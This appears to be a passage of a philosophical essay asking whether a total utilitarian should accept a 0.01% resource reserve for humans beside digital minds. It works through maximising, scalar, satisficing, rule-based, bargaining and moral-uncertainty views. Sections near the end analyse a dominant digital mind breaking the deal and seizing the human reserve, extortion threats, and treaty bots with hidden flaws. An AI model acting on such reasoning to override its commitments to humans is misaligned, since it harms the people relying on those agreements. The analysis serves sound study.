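The percentages so far apply when digital minds suffer little relative to their happiness. Suppose instead that their happiness adds up to 100 units and their suffering to 99, so net welfare is 1. A human reserve uses resources that would otherwise have supported happy minds, which cuts total happiness by 0.01%, or 0.01 units. If suffering stays the same, net welfare falls from 1 to 0.99, a 1% loss.

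| Happiness | Suffering | Net welfare | Share of net welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 100% |

The absolute loss is 0.01 units in every row. If suffering were 99.995, net welfare would be 0.005, and the reserve would reduce it to −0.005, making a slightly good future slightly bad.

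Moorhouse and MacAskill use an extreme version of this balance to criticise a different theory, on which value has an upper limit. They imagine a universe with a million galaxies of good things, a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things, and one common-sense utopia around a single star. For a total utilitarian, that universe's net value equals the value of the utopia. If humans took over that star and left it idle, the net value would fall to zero, although they would have used a tiny share of all resources.

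Whether a 0.01% reserve lowers net welfare by more than 0.01% depends on which minds it displaces. If it displaces happy and suffering minds in proportion, both totals fall by 0.01% and so does net welfare. If it displaces only suffering minds, net welfare rises. The case in the table could arise if an economy ran on unhappy workers and used whatever resources were left to run happy minds, since having fewer resources would displace the happy minds first. But a total utilitarian would be much more concerned about the suffering in such an economy, because removing 1% of it would nearly double net welfare.

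In another footnote, Häggström asks whether every sentient being might experience more suffering than pleasure. Many people report being mostly happy, but he wonders whether evolution has given us highly delusional views about our own happiness. If every life were bad on balance, the best outcome would be a world without sentient beings, with total welfare of zero. We could still say how much worse any other outcome was, but not by what percentage, because that would mean dividing by zero.

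### How good is "near-best"?

Philosophers who write about the long-term future have set numerical thresholds for terms like "near-best". The thresholds are far below 99.99%.

| Work | Term | Threshold | Measured from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | near-best future, or "eutopia" | 90% of the value of a best feasible future | extinction |
| Moorhouse and MacAskill | mostly-great future | 50% of the value of a best feasible future | extinction |
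| Greaves and MacAskill | near-best option | left open; 90% in their example | the status quo |
| Forethought | near-best action | 90%, as an illustration | an action that wastes the time or money |

Greaves and MacAskill write the threshold as (1 − ε)V*, where V* is the largest available benefit and ε is how far an option may fall short. With their example value of ε, 0.1, Option C passes easily if the status quo is an empty future, and it would pass with any ε of at least 0.0001. If the status quo is that humans already have their 0.01%, Option C delivers no benefit, so it fails for any ε below 1.

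These thresholds would allow far larger reserves than Option C if extinction counts as zero value. If digital minds used everything else as well as possible, humans could waste nearly 10% of the universe and still leave a near-best future, or waste almost half and still leave a mostly-great one. Bostrom and Shulman mention a 10% share for existing humanity. Wasting exactly that much would meet Moorhouse and MacAskill's first definition of a near-best future, which requires at least 90% of the best feasible value, but not their later one, which requires more than 90%.

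None of these works uses its threshold to mark where a loss stops mattering. Greaves and MacAskill define "near-best" to prove a claim about which options do most for the far future. Moorhouse and MacAskill want to know how many of the futures we might get would achieve most of what is possible. They say there is "nothing magical" about their 50% threshold, and that moving from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as moving from 45% to 55%. By the same reasoning, moving from 99.99% to 100% is worth as much as moving from extinction to a future with 0.01% of the best feasible value.

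Their benchmark also differs from Option B. It is a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. (The resemblance to the 99.99% in Option C is a coincidence, since their figure is a rank among possible futures.) Digital minds might use their resources inefficiently under either B or C. To be near-best, C would require them to use their resources at least 90.009% as well as in the best feasible future, while B would require 90%. The reserve would therefore affect whether the future counted as near-best only if their efficiency fell between those two figures, which are 0.009 percentage points apart.

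## Must a total utilitarian call the compromise wrong?

A total utilitarian must call Option C wrong only if they also believe people must always bring about the best outcome available. Utilitarians disagree about whether to add that rule or a different one to the theory's ranking of outcomes.

### Nothing short of the best

Most utilitarians have been maximisers, who hold that an act is right if no available alternative would produce more good, and wrong otherwise, however small the shortfall. On this view, if digital minds would get more welfare from the resources, it is wrong to keep 0.01% of all resources for humans, and also wrong to keep only the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The philosopher Alastair Norcross (2006) complains in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* that on such views "a moral miss is as good as a mile".

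The rule applies to acts, so choosing C is wrong only for someone who could bring about B instead. A legislator who can vote only for A or C must vote for C, but if B were also an option, voting for C would be wrong.

Bostrom was considering a rule of this kind when he proposed the Milky Way preserve. In the passage that Häggström criticises in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Bostrom doesn't claim that the preserve satisfies the rule. He says that someone who prefers the preserve does not have an "unconditional lexically dominant preference for acting morally permissibly". Someone with such a preference would never do wrong for the sake of anything else.

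This admission fits badly with Bostrom's point that the preserve is nearly as good "in fractional terms". If we care only about whether an act is permissible, setting aside one galaxy is just as impermissible as setting aside ten billion. The fraction is reassuring only to someone who cares how much good an act does. So when Bostrom says that his preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality, he must mean weight on the amount of good, not on doing only what the rule permits.

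Critics often say that maximising demands too much. Norcross discusses a doctor who could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a remote village. Most people would admire him for going and wouldn't condemn him for staying at home, but a maximiser must say that staying is wrong if going would do more good. A maximiser must likewise say that humans who gave digital minds 99.99% of the universe would have done wrong by keeping the rest, not gone beyond their duty.

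Norcross thinks a utilitarian could reasonably reply that morality really is this demanding. It was once common sense that women had a lower moral status than men, so a conflict with common sense doesn't refute a theory. He prefers to reply that morality makes no demands at all.

### Better and worse, without right and wrong

Norcross defends scalar utilitarianism, the view that acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, by a larger or smaller amount. He asks us to suppose that people have a duty to give 10% of their income to charity. Smith is torn between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%, and the difference is $5,000 for each. A utilitarian would try as hard to persuade Jones to give the larger amount as to persuade Smith, because the money does as much good whoever gives it. But if there were an important line between right and wrong at 10%, persuading Smith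 would matter more.

He thinks it is just as arbitrary to draw the line at the best option. In a race, we care more about the difference between first and second place than between seventh and eighth, but we also give medals to the top three, and we could have chosen a different number. For the reserve, this means that the last 0.01% matters as much as any other 0.01%, even though it completes the total and so much has come before it.

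A thought experiment from Norcross helps show whether C is slightly or vastly worse than B. Two gods, Bart and Lisa, are each about to toss a coin to choose which world to create. Bart will create either a very slightly good world (+1) or a very slightly bad one (−1). Lisa will create a world worth either +1 or +1 billion. You have time to persuade only one of them to choose the better world instead. Norcross thinks it is clear that you should talk to Lisa, even though only Bart might create a bad world.

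Suppose one person will toss a coin to choose between B and C for the Virgo Supercluster, and another will toss a coin to decide whether to kill the eight billion people now alive, with no further effects on the future. On Bostrom's figures, the first coin toss affects about 10^34 lives a century. A scalar utilitarian would talk to the first person rather than the second, because the first choice matters more than 10^24 times as much. By that comparison, C is vastly worse than B. But if a third person were choosing between C and an empty supercluster, that choice would matter 9,999 times as much as the choice between B and C, and C would seem only slightly worse than B.

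Whether C is "slightly" or "vastly" worse than B therefore depends on which other option we have in mind. The welfare gap between B and C stays the same, and it also determines how strong the moral reason to prefer B is. In *The Scalar Approach to Consequentialism*, a chapter of Norcross's later book *Morality by Degrees*, reasons for action correspond in strength to differences in net goodness. For someone who can choose only between B and C, an empty future isn't at stake, and the reason to choose B is as strong as a difference of 10^34 lives a century makes it, so "vastly worse" is the better description.

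Other reasons might still outweigh that one. Norcross says that a moral theory cannot settle how much weight each of us gives to moral reasons compared with, say, prudential ones. A person who wants their grandchildren to live could choose C while admitting that it is much worse, and a scalar utilitarian could not criticise the choice further. This view fits Bostrom's attitude to the preserve better than the maximising definition does.

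*Degrees and Demands*, a reply to Norcross's book, argues that morality does make demands, but that these sometimes come in degrees. If so, scalar utilitarianism doesn't so easily excuse humans from giving up their 0.01%. They would face a very strong demand to do so, even if nobody could say exactly what counted as meeting it.

Scalar utilitarians can still use the word "right". Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, suggests that its meaning depends on context. Roughly, an act is right if it turns out at least as well as the alternative the speakers are comparing it with. "C is right" would then be true in a parliament debating whether humans should keep everything, but false among digital minds debating whether to leave humans anything. Calling C right in this sense tells us little more than which alternative the speakers had in mind.

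### Good enough

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote proposed that utilitarians could permit acts that do enough good, even if another act would do more, a view called satisficing. If "enough" means at least 90% of the best available total, counting an empty future as zero, then C is permissible because it is close to optimal.

The philosopher Ben Bradley objected that satisficing lets people prevent better outcomes for no reason. Suppose a vandal destroys 0.01% of the affectable universe, about two million galaxies, for fun. If the galaxies were uninhabited and digital minds would otherwise have filled them, the loss is 0.01% of total welfare, the same as from a human reserve that produces almost no welfare by comparison. Any threshold that permits C because of its total welfare also permits the vandalism. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, says that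 philosophers have widely rejected satisficing for more than twenty years, and that many find it wildly implausible because it permits this sort of waste.

Bradley's objection doesn't apply to C as Shulman and Bostrom describe it, because the reserve keeps humanity alive and so isn't gratuitous. But then the benefit to humans excuses the loss, and the 99.99% doesn't excuse it by itself.

Chappell (2017) builds a version of satisficing on this idea. He thinks we should accept a worse outcome only when there is a good reason for it, such as the burden that a better outcome would place on the person acting. There is a limit to the burden morality can require, and within that limit people must do the best they can. The vandal does wrong, because sparing the galaxies would be very little burden to him. Humans who would have to die out to bring about B have a much better excuse.

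But the excuse doesn't cover all of Option C, which sets aside about 2 × 10^26 times the power needed to give everyone now alive a thousand times today's average energy use. Chappell's view seems to require humans to give up the surplus, or at least use it to run digital minds who have good lives, unless giving it up would be a serious burden.

The excuse may also depend on who chooses. If humans own everything and decide how much to give away, they bear the burden of B. If a digital mind decides, it loses nothing by choosing B, apart from any distress it feels at the disappearance of humans. A permission based on the chooser's own burden would then let humans keep a reserve but might forbid digital minds from granting them one.

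It is also unclear what burden a permanent reserve would spare the people who choose it, since they could live out their lives under a temporary one. Without a permanent reserve, they would lose the chance to have descendants, which matters enormously to some people and not at all to others.

Chappell measures burdens by effort and caps how much willpower a situation can require of anyone. Critics reply that this would permit murder in many cases, because someone with a strong enough urge to kill might need more willpower to resist than the cap allows. A version that limits other kinds of sacrifice instead might avoid this problem, but Norcross would call any particular limit arbitrary.

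### Judging the rule instead of the act

Other utilitarians judge acts indirectly. Rule utilitarians, for example, say that an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most welfare if people generally accepted them. C would then be right if those rules included sparing whoever already holds resources when more efficient beings appear.

Shulman and Bostrom expect newer digital minds to make older ones obsolete again and again, so a rule that lets incumbents keep a reserve would apply to many groups besides humans. Suppose each displaced group kept 0.01% of the resources still in general use and then produced almost no welfare by comparison. Together, the reserves would take up 9.5% of the resources after 1,000 displacements and 63% after 10,000.

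The opposite rule, which lets newcomers take everything, gives every incumbent a reason to fight. Let c be the chance that a displacement leads to a war that destroys all future welfare, and assume that sparing incumbents prevents such wars. If s is the share that each displaced group keeps, then after n displacements the expected proportion of welfare that survives is

- with sparing: (1 − s)^n
- with replacement: (1 − c)^n

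Sparing is better exactly when c, the chance that a displacement ends in total destruction, is greater than s, the share reserved, however many displacements there are. For a share of 0.01%, c would have to be above one in 10,000. That seems a low threshold for a dispute in which one side faces extinction, but nobody has a good way to estimate c.

If wars only delay the expansion into space, displacing incumbents is better by total utilitarian standards. At Ord's rate, each displacement would have to cause 5,000 century-long delays before it was worthwhile to leave incumbents 0.01% of resources. The case for the rule therefore depends almost entirely on the risk that war causes a permanent disaster.

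Even then, the best rule might be much less generous than C. Ten thousand displaced groups could each keep a star like the Sun, and together they would hold 10^−16 of the affectable universe. If a star were enough to stop a group from fighting, a rule utilitarian would have no reason to offer a fixed percentage.

Shulman and Bostrom defend the reserve by comparing humans to minorities that are expensive to protect, such as "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". Most people think it acceptable to protect these minorities. The elderly are the most useful example for a utilitarian, because nearly everyone expects to grow old and feels safer in a society that looks after old people. Digital minds can expect to become obsolete too, so a rule that protects humans might give them the same comfort.

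This reassurance would matter less if designers could choose what digital minds want. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing new minds to support the human share, and ask whether this would be objectionable, as genetically engineering children's attitudes might be. A total utilitarian has no objection in principle. But designers could also make every generation of digital minds content to be replaced. Humans might then be the only incumbents who would resist replacement, and a rule that spared only humans would do as much good as a general one while setting aside far fewer resources.

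Another difficulty is that if B really would produce more welfare than C, the best rules might include an exception for this case. Humanity will probably hand over most of the universe only once, and far more welfare is at stake than in any ordinary dispute about old and new minds. A rule utilitarian can answer that incumbents wouldn't trust a rule with such an exception, and that people are too likely to misjudge which beings are more efficient. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the argument depend on claims about how people and digital minds would behave.

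A maximiser can accept much of this reasoning without becoming a rule utilitarian. If trying to abolish the reserve would probably start a disastrous war, leaving it alone is the act that produces the most welfare. Nobody can then really choose B, and C isn't wrong even by the maximising rule.

We can also evaluate motives and blame separately from acts. People who love their children and want humanity to continue may do more good over their lives than people who would give up both because of a calculation. If so, a maximiser could think that humans who keep 0.01% act wrongly from the best possible motives. Norcross quotes Henry Sidgwick's point that utilitarians should praise a quality when praising it is useful. Praising people who gave up 99.99% of the universe would probably encourage generosity, and blaming them for keeping the rest might discourage it. A maximiser might therefore call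 their choice wrong and praise them for it anyway.

### Does "close to optimal" make C permissible?

The table compares C with the vandal's destruction of 0.01% of the universe, assuming that B is available and that the human reserve produces almost no welfare by comparison.

| Version | Option C | The vandal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | wrong | wrong |
| Scalar | worse than B by 0.01% of all welfare, but not "wrong" | worse by the same amount |
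| Satisficing, with a 90% threshold | permitted | permitted |
| Chappell's satisficing | permitted to humans, up to what they need to avoid too great a burden | wrong |
| Rule-based | permitted if the best rules spare incumbents by this much | wrong |

Only satisficing with a threshold permits C just because it is close to optimal, and it permits the vandalism for the same reason. Chappell's version and the rule-based one can distinguish the two, because on those views permissibility depends on what the loss is for. The size of the loss still matters to a rule utilitarian, since a chance of war that justifies a 0.01% reserve might not justify a 50% one. A small reserve is easier to justify, but it still needs a reason beyond its size.

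In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell argues that the main insights of maximising, satisficing and scalar views don't conflict. A total utilitarian who agreed could say that B is the best outcome, that humans aren't obliged to die out to bring it about, and that they still have a strong reason to keep no more than they need.

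## Would a total utilitarian accept the compromise before the outcome is settled?

A total utilitarian who doesn't yet know whether humans or digital minds will end up with the resources has good reason to accept Option C, because it guarantees nearly all the value they could hope for. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C at this stage (ex ante) because it hedges against moral error, reflects the variety of moral views people hold, and makes sense for reasons of game theory and practical politics.

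### What each side gains

Suppose that without a deal, B comes about with probability p and A with probability 1 − p. If B is worth 1 to a total utilitarian, A is worth r, the relative efficiency of humans, and C is worth 1 − s(1 − r), where s is the human share. The gamble between A and B is worth p + (1 − p)r. If r is below 1, C is better than the gamble exactly when

p < 1 − s

With a reserve of 0.01%, a total utilitarian accepts C whenever p is below 99.99%. This threshold is the same whether humans are half as efficient as digital minds or a trillionth as efficient, because human efficiency cancels out.

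Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is worth 90% of A to someone who values only the human side. If B is worth nothing to this person, they expect 1 − p of A's value without a deal, so they accept C when p is above 10%. In the table, 100% is the best outcome for each side and 0% is the worst.

| Chance of B without a deal | Total utilitarian, no deal | Total utilitarian, Option C | Human side, no deal | Human side, Option C |
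|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 99.99% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.99% | 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | 1% | 90% |
| 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.99% | 0.005% | 90% |

If each side has an even chance of prevailing, both gain a great deal from C. Both can still prefer C when they disagree about the odds, as they do if total utilitarians are 99% sure that digital minds will prevail and the human side is 85% sure that humans will. If the struggle has more than a 0.01% chance of destroying everything, even a total utilitarian who is certain that digital minds would otherwise prevail should accept C, because by total utilitarian standards C is worth as much as a 99.99% chance of getting everything.

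The 10% limit depends on the weakly supported assumption that C is worth 90% as much as A to the human side. If C were worth only half as much as A, the human side would accept it only if p were above 50%. Someone who wants human descendants to fill the galaxies, and values each galaxy equally, would find C worth only 0.01% as much as A and would accept it only if p were above 99.99%. Total utilitarians stop accepting C at 99.99%, so no value of p would suit both.

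### Trade between moral views

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, illustrates the general pattern with two groups competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, and winning is worth 100 to it, each side's expected value is 50. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and each side might be certain of getting about 60.

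Without such differences, there may be nothing to gain from compromise. In another of Tomasik's examples, one group wants only paperclips and has twice as much power as a group that wants only staples. If both are neutral about risk, they are indifferent between dividing the resources two to one and fighting for everything at odds of two to one. A group that gets more value from each additional unit of resources would rather fight. If the value of a happy brain grows as the square of its size, half of all matter yields only a quarter of the possible value, and a 50% chance of getting everything is worth twice that.

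Option C works if one side has diminishing returns to resources, and humans probably do. Tomasik compares this to insurance, where the company is neutral about losing a few million dollars but its customers aren't, so both benefit from the contract. He expects that satisfying people who want the human race to survive would take relatively few resources on a cosmic scale.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example similar to Bostrom's preserve. In it, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, total utilitarians settle every other accessible galaxy, and each group gets a future that is nearly as good as possible by its own standards. This might happen even if one group were a small minority.

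The essay describes weaker prospects for trade between groups that each see value as growing in proportion to resources. If one total utilitarian thinks only bliss matters and another thinks welfare consists in friendship and achievement, each might regard the other's galaxies as mostly wasted. Neither could gain much by trading unless some kind of life suited both. A total utilitarian may therefore find it easier to bargain with ordinary humans than with another total utilitarian.

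Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that when there are just two parties and their values are proportional to resources, even an ideal trade of this kind only about doubles what each gets. A total utilitarian who accepts C at even odds does almost as well, going from an expected 50% of resources to 99.99%.

Larger gains are possible when many people share a minor interest. The same article gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as civilisations of happy people, which they all value. If each acts alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain.

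The owners of a human reserve could be in this position, since 0.01% of the affectable universe is about two million galaxies. If they reached such an agreement, most of the reserve might support lives that total utilitarians value too, and the loss could fall far below 0.01%. But each owner would do best by continuing to simulate themselves while the others used their resources to support the happy civilisations. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but it is surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even if superintelligent AIs write them.

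### How large a share would they agree on?

According to Tomasik, any deal must offer each side at least what it expects to get by fighting. At even odds of winning, a total utilitarian would accept any human share up to 50%, so a deal that gives humans 0.01% is very good by their standards.

Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution to pick one deal from the range: the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. For example, when deep ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the solution on his curve gives them 88 and the animal welfarists 34, so they gain 8 and 14 respectively.

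To apply this to the reserve, we need a curve for how much humans value each possible share. Suppose value is proportional to the share raised to the power 0.0114, which makes C worth 90% of A. Many other curves would also give 90%.

| Chance of B without a deal | Human share in the Nash bargain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.13% |
| 99% | 0.011% |

On these assumptions, Option C is roughly the deal humans would reach if they had a 99% chance of losing everything. At even odds, they could negotiate for over a hundred times as much.

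Tomasik compares a growing movement to the founders of a startup, who may do better by waiting than by selling early. Humans are likely to become weaker relative to digital minds, so by the same reasoning they should make a deal early. A total utilitarian who expects digital minds to gain power might prefer to wait, but waiting would add at most 0.01 percentage points to what C guarantees and could lose everything if humans locked in A.

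Forethought adds that timing affects how easily people are satisfied. While people still lack goods that they soon get enough of, a bargain over those goods can give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants might grow in proportion to resources, and a small share would no longer come close to satisfying them.

### Threats

Bargaining can also make things worse, because one side can threaten to do something the other side hates. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been if Alice had never existed.

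A total utilitarian is easy to threaten, because suffering matters to them wherever it occurs. Suppose the owners of a reserve with a share s = 0.01% of all resources threaten to fill it with suffering minds, and can produce suffering k times as efficiently as digital minds elsewhere produce happiness. Carrying out the threat would reduce total welfare by s(1 + k) of the best possible total. That is 0.02% if k is 1 and about 1% if k is 100. If k is 10,000, the suffering would outweigh all the happiness in the rest of the universe.

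Threats can be harmful even if nobody carries them out, because people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to extortion. *Convergence and Compromise* doesn't offer a solution, and notes that researchers publish little on the subject because learning about threats can make them more likely. The safeguards Shulman and Bostrom want against creating minds that suffer would help by removing the most effective threat against a total utilitarian, but they would have to cover the human reserve as well.

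### Why the deal may not last

Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is to keep either party from trampling the other once the outcome is known. Suppose both sides accept C, and later a total utilitarian digital mind gains control of everything. The risk of A, which made the deal attractive, is gone, and seizing the reserve would raise total welfare from 99.99% of the maximum to 100%. Shulman and Bostrom warn that coercion may become easy and more attractive once a society achieves overwhelming military dominance.

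The danger of a disastrous war restrains such a digital mind only if the chance of disaster is greater than the reserve's share of resources, as with any other displaced group. That share is one in 10,000 for Option C and 10^−20 for a reserve of only the Sun's output. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure that the chance of disaster was below 10^−20, so smaller reserves are safer from a total utilitarian. On the curve above, a reserve the size of the Sun's output would still be worth about 59% of A to the human side.

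Humans can foresee the temptation to break the promise. If they think the deal has a probability f of lasting, and that they get nothing if it fails, C is worth only 0.9 × f to them. At even odds, they accept only if f is above about 56%. Otherwise they refuse, and the total utilitarian expects 50% of the maximum instead of 99.99%. A total utilitarian should therefore want to make the promise impossible to break before the outcome is settled, because this gives up 0.01% of the maximum to gain almost 50% in expectation. After the outcome is settled, the total utilitarian no longer has this reason to keep the promise, unless breaking it would make others refuse future deals.

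Total utilitarians also have to worry about humans breaking the deal. Humans hold the power at the start, so C requires them to give up 99.99% of the resources. If they kept everything, they would go from 90% to 100% of their best outcome, while the total utilitarian would lose nearly all the welfare C was supposed to produce. The humans' ten-point gain is a thousand times the 0.01 points a total utilitarian gains by seizing the reserve, though each figure is on that side's own scale.

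### What could hold it in place?

Even a small chance of betrayal adds up if it recurs often enough. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their historical rate, but in a society that runs at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. If one upheaval happened per century of digital time, and digital society ran a thousand times faster than ours, an 80-year human life would contain 800 of them. For humans to have an even chance of keeping the reserve that long, the risk of losing it in each upheaval could be no more than about 0.09%.

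Shulman and Bostrom's preferred remedy is a supermajority of digital minds that uphold the human share. This assumes that people can build minds with the motives they choose, and that those motives survive as each generation designs the next. Tomasik doubts that such complex systems would keep their goals unchanged for billions of years, and thinks galaxies out of contact might develop different values. The remedy also requires that the minds in power don't act as total utilitarians when making decisions about the reserve.

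Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between choosing a digital mind's attitudes and genetically engineering a child's. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to nature. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the implanted ones, but designers could perhaps give a digital mind a mild concern for humans that fits with everything else it wants. Shulman and Bostrom don't claim that these differences settle whether choosing a digital mind's attitudes is permissible.

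Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two parties who distrust each other could jointly build a treaty bot, an AI that would enforce their agreement, in a form that both understand. That fails if one party can't detect a flaw that the other has hidden in the design. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the other could inspect it, but that fails if the less sophisticated party can't design one that is capable enough. Humans would presumably become the less sophisticated party at some point. Both methods would then get harder as digital minds improved, so humans would need to set up the enforcement early.

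Distance makes enforcement harder still. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million to get back. He therefore suggests either dividing up space before anyone leaves or having each expedition carry all the factions in the agreed proportions, so that they can check one another locally. Mixed expeditions might work for factions of similar strength, but a faction with 0.01% of the power in each galaxy couldn't keep the others in check.

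### One person who is unsure which view is right

A single person can hedge against moral error. Someone who gives some credence to total utilitarianism and some to a view centred on humans faces the same choice between A, B and C, and must decide how to weigh the two views.

One method is to follow the theory they find most likely. They would then choose B at 51% credence in total utilitarianism, A at 49%, and never C. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, object that someone who follows a favourite theory with 10% credence may choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse than another. Greaves and Ord prefer to maximise expected moral value, which is calculated by multiplying an option's value on each theory by the credence in that theory and adding the results.

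Weighting moral theories by credence requires a common scale for their values. In Greaves and Ord's example, one population has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and another has 16 people with an average of 25. The second is better by 200 on a total view (400 against 200) and worse by 25 on an average view. With 50% credence in each view, the second population is better by 87.5 in expectation. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million doesn't change how it ranks populations, and it makes the first population far better in expectation. Neither theory includes a rule for choosing the multiplier.

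### Comparing the theories by lives

The most literal choice is to give a good human life the same value on both theories. Let t be the credence in total utilitarianism. Let L be the number of good lives lost, according to total utilitarianism, by choosing C instead of B, and let H be the number lost, according to the human-centred view, by choosing B instead of C. C has more expected value than B when (1 − t)H is greater than tL, or

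t < H / (H + L)

On Bostrom's figures for the Virgo Supercluster, L is about 10^34 lives a century. If the human-centred view counts only the 8 billion people now alive, H is about 8 × 10^9, and C is better than B only if t is below about 10^−24. If C gave each of those people a life a thousand times better, the limit would still be only about 10^−21. So even someone who thinks total utilitarianism is almost certainly false should choose B.

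If the human-centred view also counts all human descendants in proportion to their welfare, C is never best. The credence t then works just like the credence that digital minds have welfare, so everything should go to digital minds when t is above r and to humans when t is below r.

Greaves and Ord find this pattern throughout population ethics. In one example, people could settle 100,000 planets by accepting a 10% lower quality of life for a century. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of the Earth's population and half its quality of life. The total view favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settling. They say the total view "overpowers" its rivals in such cases, and they have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason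 to reject the method.

Overpowering doesn't always favour B. Some philosophers think that adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a critical level above zero. Greaves and Ord report that a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of α have the same effect as a 50% credence in a critical level of α/5. If α is 20, the effective level is 4. Digital minds with a welfare of 3 each would then count overwhelmingly against B, because there would be so many of them.

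### Giving each theory the same range

Another approach is to set each theory's best available option to 1 and its worst to 0. For total utilitarianism, B is then 1, A is 0 and C is 1 − s. For the human-centred view, A is 1, B is 0 and C is h, which Shulman and Bostrom put at 0.9. C has more expected value than B when t × s is less than (1 − t) × h, or

t < h / (h + s)

With h at 0.9 and s at 0.01%, C is better than both A and B if t, the credence in total utilitarianism, is between about 9% and 99.99%. Below that range A is better than C, and above it B is.

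| Scale | A is best | C is best | B is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives (only people now alive count for the human side) | t below about 10^−29 | between the two | t above about 10^−24 |
| Each theory's options run from 0 to 1 | t below 9% | between the two | t above 99.99% |

C has a range of credences in total utilitarianism on both scales, but on the scale of lives that range includes only extremely small credences.

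The common range depends on which options are available, because it scores the worst one as zero. If humans have already lost the power to choose A, C scores 0 for total utilitarianism and 1 for the human-centred view, B scores the reverse, and C is better only if t is below 50%. Removing A, which nobody was going to choose, has therefore lowered the limit from 99.99% to 50%. The case for hedging, like the case for bargaining, is much weaker once the outcome is settled.

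Greaves and Ord mention this dependence as a formal problem and say we could avoid it by using a wider set of options, such as all possible options, though that set is hard to define. They also mention a rival method that equalises the variance of each theory's values instead of their range. It gives nearly the same limit, 99.99%, when applied to A, B and C with equal weights.

Another worry is that a common range hides how much is at stake. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar objection to giving every individual's preferences equal weight, which would count a digital thermostat as much as a complex mind. Likewise, a common range would give a theory on which the choice between A, B and C hardly matters as much influence as one on which 10^34 lives a century depend on it. Total utilitarians will object that this ignores the size of the loss, while others will object that comparing theories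 by the number of lives favors those that involve larger numbers.

Shulman and Bostrom write that, depending on how we handle the uncertainty, we might conclude that we should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if this is probably not the best use of resources, or that we should set some aside for existing humans even if giving everything to super-beneficiaries would probably be better. They find the second conclusion more plausible, but don't offer a scale that would support it.

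### Bargaining between theories

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) treat a decision as a negotiation among parts of the person, each committed to a different theory, instead of comparing the theories' values directly. If each part's bargaining power depends on the credence in its theory, and each would get its worst outcome without agreement, we can use the curve from the earlier bargain. At 50% credence in total utilitarianism, humans get about 1.1% of resources. Maximising expected value, with the theories' values scaled to a common range, gives almost the same share when any split is possible. At 99% credence, the bargain gives humans about 0.012%, close to Option C.

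*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a simpler version, in which each theory gets resources in proportion to the person's credence in it. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar proposal for someone who can't decide between global health charities and charities for the future, and might divide her earnings 60–40 between them. Under this rule, someone who is 99.99% sure of total utilitarianism should start by reserving 0.01% of resources for humans, and someone who is 50% sure should start by reserving half. The part that favours humans might then trade most of its distant galaxies for nearby ones or for better protection, since total utilitarians don't care where resources are.

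### Which claims depend on the scale?

A total utilitarian can say that C is 99.99% of the way from A to B without comparing theories, because the figure depends only on the welfare in each outcome. In a bargain, each side compares C with its own chances of winning, so nobody has to decide how many digital lives are worth one human life. The reasons Shulman and Bostrom give from game theory and practical politics therefore don't need a common scale either.

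Whether 0.01% is a small loss to accept as insurance against moral error depends on the scale we use to compare the welfare lost if total utilitarianism is true with what humans lose if it is false. Someone with 1% credence in total utilitarianism should choose B if they compare the theories by lives, and A if they give each theory the same range. They should not choose C on either scale.
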